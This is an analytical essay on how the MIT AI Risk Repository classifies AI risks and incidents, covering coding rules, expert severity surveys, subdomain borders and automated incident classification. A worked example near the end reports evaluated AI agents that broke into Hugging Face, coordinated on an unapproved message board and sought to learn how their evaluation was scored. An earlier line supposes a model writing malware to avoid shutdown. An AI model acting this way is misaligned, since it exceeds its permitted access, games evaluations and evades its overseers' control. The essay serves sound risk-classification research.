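These failures are more likely when, for example, systems have poor information about each other, cannot make credible promises, or belong to networks in which a small error spreads. The short definition mentions conflict and collusion but not miscoordination, so a coder could mistake miscoordination for unreliability (7.3). A coder could also confuse a race between the companies that build AI, which belongs in 6.4, with a harmful contest between their systems, which belongs in 7.6.

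### Conditions listed among harms

Slattery and colleagues write that the Domain Taxonomy classifies risks "by their effects". At least four subdomains don't fit this description. A race between developers (6.4) injures people only if one of them releases something unsafe. Weak oversight (6.5), dangerous capabilities (7.2) and opacity (7.4) are also worrying mostly because of what they may lead to. In Burnham's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery similarly calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

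All four subdomains belong in the taxonomy because the paper describes what it covers as "hazards and harms associated with AI", and a hazard is a source of danger. Including them also makes sense because governments may find it easier to act on a race or a gap in the law than on each resulting injury. The phrase "by their effects" is still too narrow, because it leaves out hazards.

The mixture matters when counting harms. Suppose a company rushes out a medical system (6.4), no regulator checks it (6.5), nobody can interpret it (7.4), and it gives a patient the wrong dose (7.3). A document that listed these separately would add four entries to the database for one injured patient.

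Removing the four subdomains, which contain about 13% of the entries, wouldn't solve the problem. Subdomain 2.2 includes security weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and a failure in 7.3 could result in anything from a bad film recommendation to a death. The taxonomy also has no subdomain for physical injury or financial loss as such. Someone who wants to know how many documents warn of deaths has to read the entries.

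### Frequency and severity

Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of the database, with about 20 entries from about 15 documents, but that share is a poor measure of the topic's importance.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that ranked false information among the most severe risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about all 24 subdomains. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

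The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific protections, and once assuming that organisations and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

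These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance of catastrophe, practical protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1% | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 4% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
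| 3.1 False information | 3% | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics is one of the smallest subdomains but ties for the highest severity. The two largest, toxic content (1.2) and lack of robustness (7.3), each have 8% of the entries, but neither is among the five most severe.

The averages in the top five are so close that their order means little. Dangerous capabilities and weapons also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon fits both. Their nearly identical scores may partly reflect the same fears.

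The ranking also depends on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%, and competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five. This may be because people asked about causing harm think of the final harm rather than the race that made it more likely. Or the 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics may have been unusually worried about their own subject.

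The experts gave lower estimates for every risk when they assumed practical protections, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The last three are in domain 6. The survey didn't specify the protections, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

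The probabilities deserve more caution than the broad ranking. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Those who volunteer for such surveys may also be more worried than their colleagues. The estimated chance of catastrophe without new protections was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, but these estimates can't be added together because one disaster could count under several subdomains.

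The survey is no better a guide to AI welfare than the database. Its severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none included harm to AI systems. The experts found the scale hard to adapt, and Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main charts. They warn against reading the low ratings as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant.

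## How to place a risk, and how reliable the result is

Many risks fit several of the 24 subdomains to some degree. Slattery and colleagues followed three rules when they coded the database, and anyone placing a new risk can apply them in the same order:

1. Set aside anything that isn't a risk, or that lacks enough detail to place.
2. Read the risk as its source presents it, without guessing what the writer meant.
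3. Choose the single most relevant category.

The coders placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries and set aside the other 219. They set aside "Governance - Regulation", for example, because it is a topic with no explanation of how regulation could cause harm. They also set aside "Damage to political and economic institutions", which is a harm but is too broad to code. The seven domains' shares of risks add up to 100%, so they are apparently shares of the 1,506 placed entries, not the whole database.

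Keeping to the source's wording matters most when a description leaves something out. Suppose a writer warns that models may reveal personal data. The writer may have been thinking of hackers, but the description mentions no attack, so the risk belongs in 2.1 (privacy), not 2.2 (security).

The last rule is the hardest to apply because the domains overlap. Slattery and colleagues give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which is relevant to both misinformation (domain 3) and malicious use (domain 4). Coders could record a mixed case as "other" in the Causal Taxonomy, but the Domain Taxonomy has no such option, so they had to choose one domain.

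Each entry gets only one category. This keeps the arithmetic simple but discards the second-best fit, so readers can't tell from the domain codings how often two kinds of risk, such as arms races and unreliable weapons, come up together.

Other methods allow for more than one category. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, each incident has one or more domain labels. In *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests scoring how relevant every category is to an incident instead of choosing one.

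### Borders between domains

Slattery and colleagues haven't published a procedure for deciding close cases. The questions below are an unofficial interpretation of the subdomains' definitions and longer descriptions.

| Border | Deciding question | Where the risk goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False information; 4.1 Disinformation and influence | Does anyone intend to deceive? | No: 3.1. Yes: 4.1 |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities; 7.3 Lack of robustness | Is the problem an attack or an ordinary failure? | Attack, or a weakness open to one: 2.2. Ordinary failure: 7.3 |
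| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.1 Conflicting goals | Whose aim leads to the harm? | A person's: 4.2. The system's own: 7.1. Only an ability described: 7.2 |
| 1.3 Unequal performance; 6.1 Unfair distribution of benefits | Do people get a system that works badly for them, or do they miss out on it? | Works badly: 1.3. Miss out: 6.1 |
| 5.2 Loss of autonomy; 6.2 Inequality and employment | Do people lose control over decisions, or their work and income? | Control: 5.2. Work or income: 6.2 |

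Subdomains 2.2 and 7.3 are hard to tell apart because the longer descriptions of both mention adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make a model fail. If a driverless car misses a stop sign because someone has put misleading stickers on the sign, 2.2 is the better choice, but if the sign is covered in mud, the risk belongs in 7.3. Some writers, though, list attacks alongside fog and sensor noise as things a robust system should withstand. Their subject is the system's fragility, so 7.3 seems right even though they mention an attacker.

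Subdomain 7.2 overlaps with other subdomains by design, since its definition covers harm that dangerous capabilities may cause through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. For example, "a model can write malware" is a 7.2 risk, but it becomes 4.2 if criminals ask for the malware and 7.1 if the model writes it to avoid being shut down.

Subdomains 1.3 and 6.1 are hardest to tell apart when a risk involves language, since both descriptions mention it. Weidinger's framework, the starting point for the taxonomy, had a category for unequal access caused by hardware, software and skills, and 6.1 seems to come from that category. This supports using 6.1 for people who can't afford a system or get online to use it, and 1.3 for people who can use it but get worse results in their own language.

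A warning only about unemployment belongs in 6.2, because the definition of 5.2 doesn't include job loss. Suppose a warehouse replaces its supervisors with scheduling software. The supervisors' lost wages fall under 6.2. The remaining staff can no longer dispute their shifts with a person, which falls under 5.2.

### Three worked examples

When a chatbot tells a user that an election is on Wednesday but it is actually on Tuesday, the risk belongs in subdomain 3.1 because nobody meant to deceive. If a political campaign then notices the mistake and uses AI to send the wrong date to thousands of its opponents' supporters, that risk belongs in 4.1, whose longer description specifically includes incorrect information about electoral processes. The causal coding also changes from AI and unintentional to human and intentional, even though the false statement is the same.

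If the campaign believed the date and passed it on in good faith, 3.1 would still fit best. The case would be harder to place if the campaign knew the date was wrong but printed it on leaflets by hand, because the definition of 4.1 requires someone to use an AI system. The taxonomy would then arguably cover only the chatbot's part. If a writer describes the whole chain as one risk, the coder has to decide whether the error or the campaign is the main point.

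An autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target usually goes in 4.2, although it looks like a failure of robustness (7.3). Slattery and colleagues choose 4.2 because in most cases they see the risk as coming from "purposeful decisions made by humans controlling the weapons". They accept that autonomous weapons can also fail as other AI systems do and cause unintended harm, in which case the risk isn't limited to malicious use.

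The taxonomy briefly gave autonomous weapons their own subcategory in the seventh domain, among the failures of AI systems, before moving them.

A general warning that such weapons may kill the wrong people should therefore go in 4.2. The words "in most cases" allow exceptions. For example, a description of how fog confuses the targeting software fits 7.3 better if it leaves out the decision to use the weapon. The coders recorded only 3% of the entries in 4.2 as unintentional, so someone searching the database for weapons accidents should look in both subdomains.

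In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database lists the break-in as incident 1604. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

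Three subdomains each fit part of this:

- 7.1, because the agents pursued an aim that conflicted with what their developer wanted.
- 7.6, because they worked together in a way nobody had approved, which is close to the taxonomy's idea of collusion.
- 4.2, because it was a cyberattack. But 4.2 is about people using AI to attack, and no person had asked for this one.

The best single choice is probably 7.1, because the conflicting aim explains why the attack happened. A description that focused on the message board would fit 7.6 better. 4.2 is a weaker fit but still possible, since the coders recorded AI as the cause of 14% of the entries there. Whichever label a coder chooses, a search under the other two will miss the incident.

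### How consistent the coding is

Only one person coded each risk. Three authors shared the work and could bring difficult cases to the team. The team was stricter when it chose documents. Two people independently screened the titles and abstracts, after agreeing on 21 of 23 records in a trial. Slattery and colleagues give no comparable figure for the domain coding, and they acknowledge that coding everything twice would have reduced the risk of bias and error.

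The repository's team also hasn't tested whether people outside the team would put new risks in the same categories, and recommends that someone should. This is a big gap for a scheme meant to provide a shared vocabulary. Other researchers already rely on the repository's labels. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares the risks developers mention with harms reported in the news, used the manual labels unchanged, so any mistakes in them carried over.

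The causal codings provide some indirect evidence. Slattery and colleagues counted how often each combination of entity and intent occurs in each subdomain. If a subdomain holds one kind of risk, most of its entries should have the same combination. The table shows the most common combination in eight subdomains.

| Subdomain | Most common combination | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Fraud and targeted manipulation | Human, intentional | 77% |
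| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional | 69% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | AI, intentional | 67% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | AI, unintentional | 64% |
| 3.1 False information | AI, unintentional | 55% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI, unintentional | 42% |
| 5.2 Loss of agency and autonomy | Other, other | 35% |
| 6.2 Inequality and employment | Human, intentional | 25% |

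In each subdomain of domain 4, between 68% and 77% of the entries are classified as human-caused and intentional. This is partly true by definition, because a risk without a human who means harm would usually be placed in another domain. In subdomain 5.2, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 35% of the entries, and in the most common combination both are mixed or unclear. Slattery and colleagues suggest that writers disagree more about such risks, or that the risks are more complicated.

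I wouldn't read too much into either result.

A category can have a mixed profile and still be easy to recognise. The most common combination for environmental harm (6.6) accounts for only 36% of its entries, but few people would misplace a warning about data centres' water use. A uniform profile also doesn't show that a second coder would have made the same choices.

The profiles are more useful as a check on a new placement. For example, only 2% of the entries in 1.1 are intentional, so anyone who puts a racist propaganda campaign there should probably consider 4.1 instead.

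### Sorting real incidents automatically

The taxonomy's other large test is on past events. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database. The model summarises each incident, identifies the harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and the causal categories. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate request. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so people can trace mistakes.

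The AI Incident Database publishes counts for the five largest domains, and the other two account for the remaining incidents, about 40 of the 988 classified. The last column gives each domain's share of the risks in the literature.

| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Malicious actors & misuse | 283 | 29% | 16% |
| 7 AI system safety, failures & limitations | 261 | 26% | 26% |
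| 1 Discrimination & toxicity | 219 | 22% | 14% |
| 3 Misinformation | 109 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 Privacy & security | 76 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 and 6 together | about 40 | 4% | 26% |

Domain 7 has the same share in both columns, but the contents are very different. The classifier put 253 of the domain's 261 incidents in 7.3, so at most eight concern misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, opacity or AI welfare. None are in 7.6, because the database uses an older version of the taxonomy, with 23 subdomains and no multi-agent category. Someone using that version couldn't label the Hugging Face break-in as multi-agent.

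The figure for domains 5 and 6 is probably low because inequality and lost autonomy build up over many events, and people rarely report them as a single incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page says its severity ratings also miss diffuse harms, such as the displacement of workers.

The counts also depend on the date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 paper on incident reporting, points out that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers more of it, with 1,600 incidents according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. In an earlier view of the tracker, 35% of incidents were in domain 4 and 22% were in domain 7. For incidents reported in 2025 alone, domain 4's share was 57%. Most of the domain 4 incidents (329 of 426) were in 4.3, so much of the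 growth is probably in reports of scams and deepfakes. Reporting is voluntary, and more reports don't necessarily mean that more incidents occurred.

### Does the classifier agree with experts?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on its incident pages that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. In November 2026 it still described its article on this as forthcoming, but it had published a pilot study on 30 June that covers domain and subdomain labels.

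Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the model. The sample had one incident from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers then settled their disagreements, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed labels.

On domains, most models scored about as well as the two reviewers had when compared with each other. On subdomains, some models fell short by about ten percentage points. With ten incidents, that is a difference of one answer, and the initiative doesn't treat it as meaningful. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached the human level on subdomains too, after the team had clarified the instructions for rating risk under the EU's AI Act. Those changes had nothing to do with subdomains, so the improvement was probably chance.

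The results are encouraging for domains, but the sample had only ten incidents, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no example. The study also can't show which categories are hardest to tell apart. Matching human agreement can be a low standard, too. When the two reviewers rated the severity of harms, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The pilot doesn't validate the repository's own codings either, because news reports of an event usually contain more detail than a framework's one-line description of a risk. The initiative plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents to test the revised instructions, and it intends to reclassify the full set of reports. Until then, an incident's domain label is fairly safe to use in a broad comparison, but anyone relying on a subdomain label should read the incident report.
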